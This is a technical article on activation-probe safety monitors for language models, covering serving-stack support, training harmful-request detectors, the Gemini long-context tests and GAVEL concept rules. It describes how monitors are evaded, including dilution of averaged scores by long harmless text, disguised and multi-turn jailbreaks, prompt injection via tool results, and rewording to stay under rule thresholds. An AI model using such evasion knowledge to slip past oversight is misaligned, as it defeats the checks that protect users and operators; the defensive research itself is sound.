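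An attention probe may have several heads, each with its own weights and values. With ten heads, the server keeps 20 numbers per conversation, or 80 bytes at four bytes each, whereas keeping one layer's activations for a 10,000-token conversation would take 143 megabytes at Kimi K3's width. Computation grows linearly with the length of the text, as it does for a simple average.

The example also shows that the average falls again when harmless text follows the hostile instruction, which is a weakness. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried probes that average scores over a sliding window of ten tokens and keep the highest average. These probes also need little memory, since the server stores only the scores in the current window and the highest average so far.

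A running state this small makes several of the optimisations easier to accommodate. The server can carry it from one chunk of a prompt to the next, send it to the machine that handles decode, or store it next to a cached prompt. With speculative decoding, the server has to wait until the large model accepts a token before adding that token's score. Otherwise, a rejected token's score could set a maximum that lasts for the rest of the conversation.

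Kramár and colleagues studied probes only on users' inputs and left outputs to future work. Their algorithm lets a probe run with little compute while the model writes its answer, but a probe trained on prompts may not work well on text the model writes.

### When to block

The earliest useful time to check activations is the end of prefill. The server can hold back the first token until it has checked the score, which delays the response only once. If the score is too high, the server can start a refusal or another response instead of the answer. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for agents that reads the last token of the prompt and estimates the probability that the agent's next action will follow an instruction injected through a tool result.

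A check at this point can't cover what the model has yet to write. An innocent-looking question may lead to a harmful answer, and an agent may change course during long reasoning. Monitoring during output covers these cases, but the user may already have read part of the answer when the score crosses the threshold. Each token's score also reaches the CPU only after the pass that produced it, and the next pass may have begun by then.

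A short buffer helps with both problems. At 113 tokens a second, if the server always holds back the latest 20 tokens, the answer starts 0.18 seconds later and then flows at the normal speed. If the score crosses the threshold at token 300, the user has already received 280 tokens. That may be acceptable for a dangerous recipe, since those tokens may be mostly introduction, but a stolen password easily fits into them.

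Tool calls are easier to stop, because the agent's software can't run a call until it is complete. The server can score every token of the call and release it only if the score stays low. In the earlier example of an invoice with a hidden instruction, this would stop the email with the customer list before it left the company, even if the probe had missed the instruction.

Checking afterwards adds no delay and allows methods that need more computation, such as a large language model that judges the whole conversation. It suits harm that builds up over many requests, where the remedy is to investigate or close an account. It can't prevent an agent from sending an email or deleting a file. A company that lets its agents do such things therefore needs at least one check that finishes before the action, and can leave slower analysis for later.

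### What vLLM and SGLang support

Both servers can export activations, but as of late 2026 neither has a ready-made way to run a probe and act on its score. vLLM added export in version 0.18.0. According to Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the feature was mainly meant to help developers train draft models for speculative decoding, many of which use the large model's activations as input.

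The feature reuses vLLM's existing code for passing activations to a draft model. The developers created a dummy draft model that makes no guesses and only stores the activations it receives. It keeps them in the same kind of memory as the attention cache, so they survive prompt caching. Another component then writes them to a file for each request.

The design has drawbacks for a live monitor. According to the project page for IBM's *vLLM Hook*, a plug-in that offers an alternative, the dummy model leaves less memory for the attention cache. It also occupies the setting that a real draft model would use, so an operator would probably have to give up speculative decoding. Activations from four layers for an 8,000-token prompt take up 268 megabytes even for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the monitor has to read all of this back from a file.

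The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved only the prompt's activations and made the server wait while it wrote them. According to vLLM's documentation page *Hidden State Extraction*, the feature can now include output tokens and write files in the background, but operators still have to turn off chunked prefill. Without chunked prefill, one long document could delay everyone else's answers on a busy service. The page also warns against letting untrusted customers choose where the server saves the files, since they could write anywhere on it.

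IBM's plug-in is closer to what a security team needs. The first version was far too slow for live traffic. Even at one request per second, Yu and colleagues measured a typical wait of 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds without the plug-in. Ko and colleagues released a redesigned version in November 2026 that works inside recorded graphs by default. They describe the remaining overhead during decoding as small but give no figure. The plug-in captures the vectors during the model's pass and scores them afterwards, so an operator who wants to block an answer still has to write code to hold it back.

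SGLang has a launch option that returns activations with the response and another that attaches custom Python hooks to chosen parts of the model. The hooks can run a probe, but because they are ordinary Python, they don't run inside a recorded graph. Operators can switch off recording separately for prefill and decode, so a team that only wants to check prompts could accept slower prefill and keep decoding fast. To monitor answers at full speed, the team would have to build the probe into the recorded graph.

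## Training a detector for one behaviour

A team that can read activations still has to turn a security concern into a test. To detect requests to its assistant for help with cyberattacks, for example, it has to decide which requests count, collect examples, choose a layer, fit a probe and combine the probe's scores for many tokens into one score. Fitting the probe is the easiest of these steps. Poor examples and poor ways of combining scores have both produced probes that looked nearly perfect in testing but failed on new data.

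### Deciding what counts

The word "cyberattack" is too vague to label examples with. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) writes that the correct label depends on the text, the person's intent and the context, such as whether they have permission. A probe can't verify intent or permission, so Schwarz judged each request as written and labelled it harmful if fulfilling it would materially help someone do harm, not merely because it contained dangerous vocabulary.

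Separating attacks from harmless security questions takes people who know what attackers and defenders ask for. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts choose and label the short examples for their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A question about how to carry out an SQL injection, which slips commands into a database query, counted as an attack. A question about how intruders broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 and a request to check code for weaknesses both counted as harmless.

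### Harmless requests that look harmful

A probe trained to tell apart downloaded public sets of harmful and ordinary requests can miss most harmful requests from other datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven open-weight models in *False Sense of Security*. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but on harmful requests from other datasets, the best probe caught 43 percent and the worst caught none.

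To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 percent of these harmless requests. When the researchers reworded the same requests, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes had largely learned a style of phrasing, but they also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which most of the probes it compared flagged a discussion of game strategy.

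If phrasing alone separates the training examples, a probe may learn to detect phrasing rather than meaning. The remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. Schwarz measured how much this matters with 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after a break-in.

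Schwarz first trained probes for five models on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. On broad test data, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect. On the matched pairs, the same probes, at the same thresholds, caught 94 to 100 percent of the harmful requests but also flagged 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate ones. More flexible classifiers trained on the same examples flagged at most 21 percent of the legitimate requests but caught only 20 to 67 percent of the harmful ones.

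Better examples helped much more than better classifiers. When Schwarz trained probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, AUROC rose to between 0.98 and 0.995. The activations already contained the distinction. These results may overstate how well the probes work, because language models wrote the pairs and much of the distinction was detectable from wording alone. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases reached 0.955 after training on the same pairs.

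Passing one public test of look-alikes is weak evidence that a probe is ready. Wang and colleagues took their alarming but harmless questions from XSTest, a public collection. Schwarz's original probes flagged at most 1.2 percent of XSTest, yet they flagged most of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs. A team therefore needs look-alikes from its own traffic, because the alarming questions that staff ask in a bank's fraud department differ from those in a hospital's pharmacy.

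Look-alikes can also help a detector catch more attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers found that adding training examples from a written list of harmless topics improved text classifiers' robustness to attacks by more than 40 percent, probably because a classifier with fewer false positives can run at a lower threshold. In early experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by adding harmless topics that a previous version had wrongly refused.

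If examples from one dataset appear in both training and testing, a probe can score well by recognising the dataset rather than the behaviour. David and Fomin (2026) avoided this in *Prompted to Discriminate* by holding out one dataset at a time for testing and training on the rest. A company can do the same with types of attack, for example by leaving every prompt injection out of training and then testing whether the probe catches them.

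### Choosing a layer

Early layers mostly represent words and grammar, and later ones represent more of the meaning. Engineers can't tell from theory which layer is best for a given behaviour, so they usually fit a simple probe at every layer and keep the one that best separates validation examples with the behaviour from those without it. In Schwarz's search, the best layer was the 11th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and the 48th of 64 in Qwen 2.5 32B. Engineers can automate this search and don't need to understand cyberattacks to run it.

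Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector. About 1.4 percent of a set of recorded jailbreak attempts got through, and more attacks succeeded when they used fewer layers.

Training a detector on every layer makes experiments harder, because the training data grows with the number of layers. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving one layer's activations to disk and reusing them to test many probe designs. Anthropic's researchers recommend running the model again during training, because activations from every layer take up too much space to store. A small team could start with one layer and add more only if the detector makes too many errors.

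### Fitting the probe

The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for the harmful examples and subtract the average for the harmless ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Defense*, a companion page to the notes on Hurd's talk, recommends using hundreds to thousands of labelled prompts. Suppose a toy model's activations have two entries, and the harmful average is (5, 5) and the harmless average is (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

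There are two common ways to compare a new activation x with this direction:

scalar projection = x · v

cosine similarity = (x · v) ÷ ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The projection measures how far the activation extends along the direction, while the cosine does not depend on the activation's length. The table compares three activations.

| Activation | Length | Projection | Cosine |
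|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| B = (0, 10) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| C = (8, −1) | 8.1 | 4 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same cosine with the direction, although B extends twice as far along it. C has the same projection onto the direction as A but a much larger component perpendicular to it.

A linear probe computes σ(w · x + b), where w · x is the projection of x onto the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. If w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is −5, then w · x + b is −1 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C, and σ turns these values into scores of 0.27, 0.95 and 0.27.

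Logistic regression finds better values for w and b by correcting errors. A basic version adds the following to w after each example, and makes the same change to b without the factor x:

change in w = step size × (label − score) × x

If A is a harmful example, its label is 1 and its score of 0.27 is too low by 0.73. With a step size of 0.1, the correction changes w to (0.6, 1.17) and b to −4.93, which raises A's score to 0.71. The procedure repeats such corrections over all the examples until the errors stop shrinking.

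Alain and Bengio, who introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), noted that fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. An engineer can therefore use a standard library and expect a good result for the data. In Schwarz's experiments, logistic regression on the original examples raised AUROC on the matched pairs by 0.015 to 0.097 compared with subtracting averages, a useful gain but smaller than the one from training on matched pairs.

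### Direction and strength

Hurd's talk proposed testing both the direction of an activation and its strength. In *Glass-Box Security*, his example rule for file deletion requires a cosine above 0.85 and a strength above 0.60. The notes define strength as the projection compared with the activation's total magnitude. But dividing the projection by the activation's own length gives the cosine again:

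strength = (x · v) ÷ ‖x‖ = cosine similarity

For activation A, this is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80, the same as its cosine. If both conditions use the same layer, any activation that passes the first also passes the second, so the second is redundant.

Hurd wanted the strength test to remove false alarms in which a concept is present but minor. He compared stealing from a bank with stealing a pen from a bank. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Defense* argues that if a text about filing taxes briefly touches on financial crime, only the strength test would show how small a part the crime plays. But the cosine is also low when the crime contributes only a small part of a large activation.

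The second test adds information only if it uses the raw projection. A rule that required a cosine above 0.7 and a projection above 6 would flag B and ignore A. This may not improve a real detector, because a longer activation is not always a stronger sign of the concept. Activations vary in length between layers and tokens for reasons unrelated to the topic, and most current models rescale the vector before each layer uses it. A team can test whether the raw projection helps by fitting one detector with it and one without it, then comparing their errors on labelled traffic.

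### From many tokens to one score

The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to read only its last token. David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, improved on this with little extra computation. Building on work by Tillman and Mossing, they appended an instruction to the user's message telling the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The probe read the last token of the instruction. The server then discarded the added text, so the user's answer didn't change.

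The instruction raised AUROC by up to about 4 points out of 100 on datasets left out of training, and it helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. Asking the model to sort inputs into classes named only A and B worked about as well, so most of the gain came from asking for a classification. Naming the real classes helped when the threshold allowed very few false alarms. The best wording differed between probes, and one neutral instruction reduced a Llama probe's AUROC on one dataset from 83 to 63, so a team should test its own wording.

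Alternatively, a detector can score every token and combine the scores. This also helps engineers find errors, because they can colour a text by token score to see which words raised the result, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Kramár and colleagues compared five main ways of combining scores.

| Probe | How it combines token scores |
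|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all tokens equally |
| Moving average | At each token, averages the new score with the previous result, then keeps the highest result |
| Attention | Averages all tokens, with more weight on those the probe rates as important |
| MultiMax | Keeps the highest score from each of several heads and adds them up |
| Rolling attention | Takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest |

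The mean and moving-average probes were linear. The others first passed each activation through a neural network with two layers of 100 units. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. They used the same set to choose the probe's threshold.

### The Gemini tests

The researchers trained the detector on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 conversations that built up to an attack over several turns, as well as on harmless look-alikes. The main training set contained no very long prompts. They deliberately used a different kind of data for the tests. For example, the ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, while none of those in the validation set were.

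The researchers built very long test prompts by combining short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and they made the harmful ones in a similar way. Two other test sets contained disguised attacks. One used existing public jailbreaks, and the other used new disguises written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each method missed.

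| Method | Short | Very long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | New disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
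| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

Every method missed between 9 and 15 percent of short attacks, so a team that tested only short prompts might have chosen the attention probe. On very long prompts, the attention probe missed 88 percent of attacks and the mean probe 99 percent, while the selected probe missed 3 percent. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed seven.

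The comparison may also be unfair to the mean probe because Kramár and colleagues had tuned their training set-up for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Better tuning might have reduced the mean probe's errors on short prompts, but it is very unlikely to have made the probe work well on long ones.

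#### How an average hides an attack

Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and 200 of them ask for help with a cyberattack. Each of those 200 tokens scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the detector raises an alarm above 0. The average is:

(200 × 10 − 899,800 × 1) ÷ 900,000 = −0.998

Without the harmful passage, the average would be −1. Ordinary variation between prompts would easily hide that difference of 0.002. In a 400-token prompt, the same passage would produce an average of 4.5 and set off the alarm. To set off the alarm in the long prompt, each harmful token would have to score about 4,500.

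Attention weights delay the problem. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 10,000-token prompt, the 200 harmful tokens then receive 75 percent of the total weight, and the weighted average is 7.3. In the 900,000-token prompt, they receive only 3 percent, and the average is −0.65. A weight of 148 is more than enough for short training prompts, so training does little to increase it.

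Text monitors have this weakness too. *LongGuard* (2026) tested language models that screen text for unsafe content. When harmless text surrounded the unsafe part, the models caught 76 percent of cases at 250 tokens and 25 percent at 32,000. Repeating the unsafe content in the longer text kept detection about 42 percentage points higher, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. In the Gemini tests, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 percent of the very long attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 percent.

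#### Why a maximum raises false alarms

Taking the highest score solves the dilution problem, because harmless text can't lower a maximum. But every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose each harmless token has a one in ten million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.01 percent chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 9 percent chance. The next table shows the percentage of harmless inputs that each method flagged.

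| Method | Ordinary short | Short look-alikes | Multi-turn look-alikes | Ordinary very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Moving average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.8 |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 |

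The MultiMax detector missed almost no long attacks but flagged 7.8 percent of ordinary long prompts, compared with 0.3 percent of ordinary short ones. A version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless for developers who routinely paste large code repositories into an assistant.

The selected probe reduces false alarms by requiring several neighbouring tokens to score high. If one stray token in a ten-token window scores 8 and the other nine score −1, their plain average is −0.1, which is below the threshold. Ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 10 average 10, however long the rest of the prompt is. The actual probe weights the tokens within each window, so a stray token can have more than a tenth of the weight.

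The moving average smooths much less, because half of each result comes from the latest token. The same stray token would lift it from −1 to 3.5. This helps explain why the moving-average probe flagged so many harmless long prompts and conversations.

### Why training on long prompts cost 22 times more

The other solution is to train on long prompts, so that the probe learns larger attention weights. This cut the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88 percent to 1.3 percent, but training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts alone.

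Training a probe on long prompts takes extra accelerator time, mainly because of the data that has to be moved. Google hasn't published Gemini's width, but at the width of Kimi K3, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt fill 13 gigabytes. The 3,175 listed training examples would fill about 23 gigabytes if they averaged 500 tokens each, which is less than two of those long prompts. A machine can load the short examples into its accelerators' memory once and pass over them 1,000 times. A large set of long prompts doesn't fit, so the machine has to keep reloading activations. The probe does so little arithmetic on each activation that the accelerators would spend much of their time waiting for data.

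Kramár and colleagues wrote software to load the data faster, which made their use of the accelerators about five times more efficient. The extra cost may be acceptable for a company training one probe, but it becomes a serious obstacle when engineers want to compare dozens of designs, training each from 100 starting points. The rolling probe avoids this cost with almost the same accuracy, because a ten-token window looks similar in short and long prompts.

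### Conversations and disguised requests

The selected probe still missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes harmful over several messages. One likely reason is that the researchers trained it on only 41 such attacks. With a ten-token window, the probe can detect a gradual attack only if the activations in that window reflect the earlier messages, and it had little chance to learn that pattern from 41 examples.

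The moving-average probe missed only 5 percent of multi-turn attacks but flagged 75 percent of harmless conversations about security, so it mostly reacted to the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent of the attacks and flagged 20 percent of the harmless conversations. No method caught nearly all the attacks while leaving nearly all the harmless conversations unflagged.

More examples of gradual attacks would probably help, although the study didn't test how much. Adding more of the kind of data already collected may not improve the detector. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe for Claude performed as well when trained on a quarter of their examples as on larger amounts. A team that already has thousands of short attacks should therefore label whole conversations next.

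The 42 percent miss rate on newly disguised requests is more troubling. An automated grader had checked that Gemini's answers to successfully disguised requests were as harmful as an unrestricted version's answers to the plain requests. Gemini had therefore interpreted these requests correctly, yet the probe, which read a middle layer during the prompt, often gave them a low score. This weakens the argument that correctly interpreting a disguised request always leaves a trace that a probe can use. The trace may lie along a different direction or in another layer, or appear only once the model starts to answer. No probe in the study reliably stops attackers who adapt to it.

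#### Training a probe on answers

Checking the answer as well as the prompt may catch some disguised requests, but it creates a labelling problem. People or classifiers usually label a whole exchange, while the probe has to score it token by token as the model writes. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, and only one goes on to explain how to make a weapon. The lesson appears once with a harmful label and once with a harmless one, so ordinary training pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5, even though the lesson itself is harmless.

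Cunningham and colleagues solved this by weighting the training errors. They first averaged the scores, before applying σ, over a sliding window of 16 tokens. They then weighted each position's error in proportion to e raised to the power of its averaged score, so a position with an average of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with an average of −4. A low score on the opening lesson therefore adds almost nothing to the training error, as long as the probe gives a high score to the part about the weapon. In a harmless exchange, any high score receives a large weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

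The averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using them together worked best. The resulting probe almost matched a text classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

### Who needs to do the work

Much of the machine-learning work can be automated. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design a probe. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that takes maximums. This probe missed 4.8 percent of the very long attacks, and its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected probe. However, the search used some long prompts to score the designs, and the researchers had to keep checking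 that it wasn't exploiting noise in the scores.

A company must decide for itself whether to block a request for working exploit code, because a search of this kind can't settle that. Making that decision and choosing the examples require security knowledge. Extracting activations, keeping training and test data apart, and designing the training method require machine-learning skill. Combining token scores requires both. A security engineer knows that an attack may occupy 200 tokens of a very long document, and a machine-learning engineer knows that averaging the scores would hide it.

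## Writing rules over named concepts

A probe is only a list of weights, so when a phishing probe flags a harmless newsletter, the analyst can't see what triggered the alert or how to correct the probe. Another company could use the corrected probe only if it ran the same model.

Analysts write human-readable rules to detect malware and network attacks. A YARA rule is a text file that lists patterns and a logical condition for combining them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Yara rules* (2025) describes how Apple uses such rules in the malware scanners built into macOS. Snort rules serve the same purpose for network traffic.

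Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to activations in *GAVEL*. Their system, also called GAVEL, detects small named concepts in a model's activations and lets an analyst combine them in logical rules. They published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then took it to Black Hat USA, a security conference. In July, SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* described it as still a research project.

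### From example sentences to named elements

GAVEL's building block is the "cognitive element", a named unit of what the model is doing or writing about at a given token. The paper defines 23 of them. Seven are instructions to the user, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, and six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human. The other seven are topics, including taxation and payment tools. A token can have several elements or none.

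To build the element for threats, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short threatening sentences. Feeding these to the monitored model produced only a weak signal, so they told that model to think about making threats while revising each sentence, and recorded its activations as it wrote the revision. This gave more accurate detectors than feeding in the sentences or asking for a revision without naming the concept.

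GAVEL reads the output of attention, one of the two results that each layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. In tests on Mistral 7B, attention outputs caught 95.5 percent of misuse on average, compared with 82.3 percent for activations from inside the feed-forward networks, and cut false positives on general harmless data from 20 percent to 1 percent. The best results came from layers 13 to 26 of the model's 32. Joining the outputs of those 14 layers gives a vector of 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 numbers per token.

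A small recurrent network reads these vectors five tokens at a time and outputs a probability for each element. The researchers trained it on one element at a time, but it learned to recognise several at once. In 54 percent of the test conversations, at least one token exceeded the thresholds for more than one element. The network uses about 150 megabytes of GPU memory and adds 0.21 milliseconds (0.7 percent) to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral 7B needs per token.

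### A phishing rule at work

A rule combines elements with AND, OR and NOT, and names an action to take when the condition is true. The action can be to stop the model, replace its answer with a prepared one, or steer its activations away from the behaviour. The paper's rule for phishing has this condition:

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for an email from "the IT department" about full mailboxes, and the model starts to write it. GAVEL checks the rule against a running list of every element it has detected in the conversation.

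| Text the model writes | Elements detected so far | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Your mailbox is almost full. | create content | false |
| From Friday, new messages will bounce. | create content | false |
| Click the link below | create content, click/enter | true, so the model stops |
| and confirm your password. | (the model never writes this) | |

The analyst who receives the alert can see that the rule fired because the model was creating content and telling someone to click. GAVEL also marks the words that triggered each element.

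The analyst can see just as easily that the rule may flag harmless conversations. An office party invitation that asks people to click a link to reply meets its condition. A conversation in which the model drafts a newsletter and, ten messages later, tells the user to click "Save" also meets it, because the rule doesn't require the two elements to belong together. An analyst could add an element for impersonating an organisation, or count only elements detected within the last few hundred tokens. GAVEL allows shorter windows like this, but in its experiments the window usually covered the whole conversation.

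Readable rules can still contain mistakes. The paper gives the phishing rule both as a formula and in a syntax modelled on Snort and YARA, but the second version has "grant" where the formula has "provide/give". These are separate elements, since "grant" covers giving permissions or access and "provide/give" covers giving information. Anyone can spot this error by comparing the two versions, which would be impossible with two lists of weights.

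A rule can also return a score instead of a yes or no, so that a team can adjust its sensitivity. When a rule requires several elements together, GAVEL takes the geometric mean of their probabilities:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

The rule for online shopping scams requires personal information, a payment tool and an instruction to the user. If the first two each have a probability of 0.9 and the third has a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.34. An ordinary average would be 0.62, which might set off an alarm even though one required element is almost certainly missing.

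### How accurate the rules were

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse. Two were cybercrimes, phishing and SQL injection. Four concerned psychological harm: encouraging delusions, election propaganda, racism and anti-LGBTQ content. The other three were scams, in which the model posed as a tax official, a romantic partner or a shop's customer support.

For each category, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics, each with 7 to 18 exchanges. The researchers used 50 of the harmful conversations to set the elements' thresholds and tested on the rest. The table gives average results on Mistral 7B for GAVEL and five of the methods they compared it with. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged.

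| Method | How it works | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Rules over elements | 0.99 | 96% | under 1% |
| Activation classifier | One label per misuse category | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's text classifier | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |
| RepBending | Altered model that refuses harmful requests | 0.87 | 87% | 2% |
| OpenAI's moderation API | Text classifier | 0.69 | 69% | 0% |
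| CAST | Directions in activation space | 0.68 | 59% | 60% |

The most important comparison is with the activation classifier, which also reads attention outputs and differs from GAVEL mainly in learning whole categories. It flagged 35 percent of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none. But the researchers trained this classifier only on harmful conversations. Schwarz's experiments with matched pairs showed that training on harmless look-alikes improves a probe substantially, so a classifier trained on both kinds of conversation might have closed most of the gap. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rules are more precise than a well-trained probe, though GAVEL does save work by needing no harmless training data.

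The text classifiers were also at a disadvantage. OpenAI's moderation API did no better than chance on election propaganda and on all three scams, presumably because its categories don't cover them.

GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversation. The researchers ran it on 500 conversations from each of two public collections, and it flagged 0.8 percent of those from DialogSum but 8.8 percent of those from UltraChat. The activation classifier flagged only 3 percent of the UltraChat conversations. Some rules are probably too broad for general use. The condition for election propaganda is simply "create content AND electoral politics", which also describes a student's essay on voting systems.

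GAVEL's rules also worked on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model with the same example sentences and conditions, though the signals from smaller models were sometimes noisier. Although the training sentences were all in English, GAVEL caught 86 to 98 percent of harmful conversations in four categories tested in Spanish and Mandarin, and flagged at most 2 percent of harmless ones. This supports Ameisen's view that models represent general concepts in much the same way in different languages.

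### Letting a language model draft the rules

The researchers recommend starting with a specific misuse, such as "a scam over the phone in which the caller claims to be a tax official", listing the elements it needs, and joining them in a condition. For this scam, the paper uses only "threaten AND taxation". If the elements are too narrow, the analyst needs a long rule to cover every variant. Elements that are too broad cause the kind of false alarms that a general "cybercrime" detector produces.

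GAVEL comes with an open-source tool that automates much of this. An analyst describes the problem in a chat, and language models propose rules, check which elements already exist, and write example sentences for any that are missing. A separate language model reviews the results. The tool also generates test conversations. An interface called GAVEL Studio lets the analyst edit rules and see which elements are active at each token.

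Rules written entirely by the tool caught 97 percent of political risk cases, 98 percent of homophobic texts, 91 percent of racist texts and 76 percent of requests for help with phishing in samples from public test sets. These figures are promising for a first draft, but they cover only harmful texts, and a rule that flagged everything would score 100 percent. An analyst would still have to run each draft on harmless traffic before using it.

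### Hurd's YARA-style rule

In a talk two months after the GAVEL paper appeared, Hurd proposed adding an AI module to YARA itself. In his rule for file deletion, as *Glass-Box Security* records it, the module would calculate the cosine and strength scores. The analyst would write only the concept's name, the layers to read (12 and 18) and a threshold for each score. The rule does not specify whether the cosine must pass its threshold at both layers, at either one or on average.

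The proposal appeals mainly because security teams already know YARA and have software for testing and distributing its rules. Hurd also wanted rules to use facts from the surrounding systems, such as which machine and application a request came from, so that they could allow for each agent's normal work. For decisions about tool calls, he favoured Cedar, a language for specifying what each agent may do.

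Neither the YARA module nor Starseer's development kit was public when Hurd spoke in March 2026, and neither seems to have been made public by late 2026. Anyone can download and test GAVEL, so it is the better guide to how well such rules work.

Hurd's example also puts layer numbers in the rule, which ties it to one model. Layers 12 and 18 are halfway and three-quarters of the way through a 24-layer model. In the 93-layer Kimi K3, both fall in the first fifth, where the activations may not yet represent what the text means. GAVEL leaves layer numbers out of its rules and chooses the layers when it trains the detector for each model.

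### What organisations can share

A GAVEL rule and the example sentences behind its elements are plain text, so any organisation can use them. The *GAVEL* slides (Pankajakshan, Zloczower and colleagues, 2026) sketch public rulesets for phone scams, malicious coding and a government standard, which a model's owner could copy and edit. A language model can write the example sentences, so they need not contain customer data.

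The trained network and its thresholds don't transfer, so each organisation has to run the sentences through its own model, record the activations, choose layers, train the network and set a threshold for every element. This takes little computing. With 23 elements and 300 sentences each, and assuming 50 tokens per revision, the model has to write 345,000 tokens. Mistral 7B would take about three hours at the speed measured for GAVEL, and much less if it processed many sentences at once.

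Checking the results is the greater burden. Besides the 50 harmful conversations per category, the researchers used 20 verified conversations per element to set thresholds. An organisation that copies a rule also has to test what each element detects on its own model. Two companies may both have an element called "threaten", but if one company's detector also reacts to stern payment reminders, the same rule will behave differently at each company.

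Owners can change their safeguards without retraining the detector, as the paper says, but only if the new rules reuse existing elements. When the researchers wrote a rule for covert advertising in medical advice, they needed elements such as healthcare, promoting and being deceptive, none of which were among the original 23. Adding an element requires collecting its activations and retraining the network.

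Public rules also help attackers. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe an attack in which someone gets harmful text from a model without activating the elements that a rule requires. They leave tests of it to future work but expect it to be difficult, because a tax scam, for example, is weaker without threats. But an attacker who has the same open-weight model and the published sentences can build a similar detector and reword a request until the elements stay below their thresholds. An organisation can make this harder by keeping some of its elements private, which GAVEL allows.

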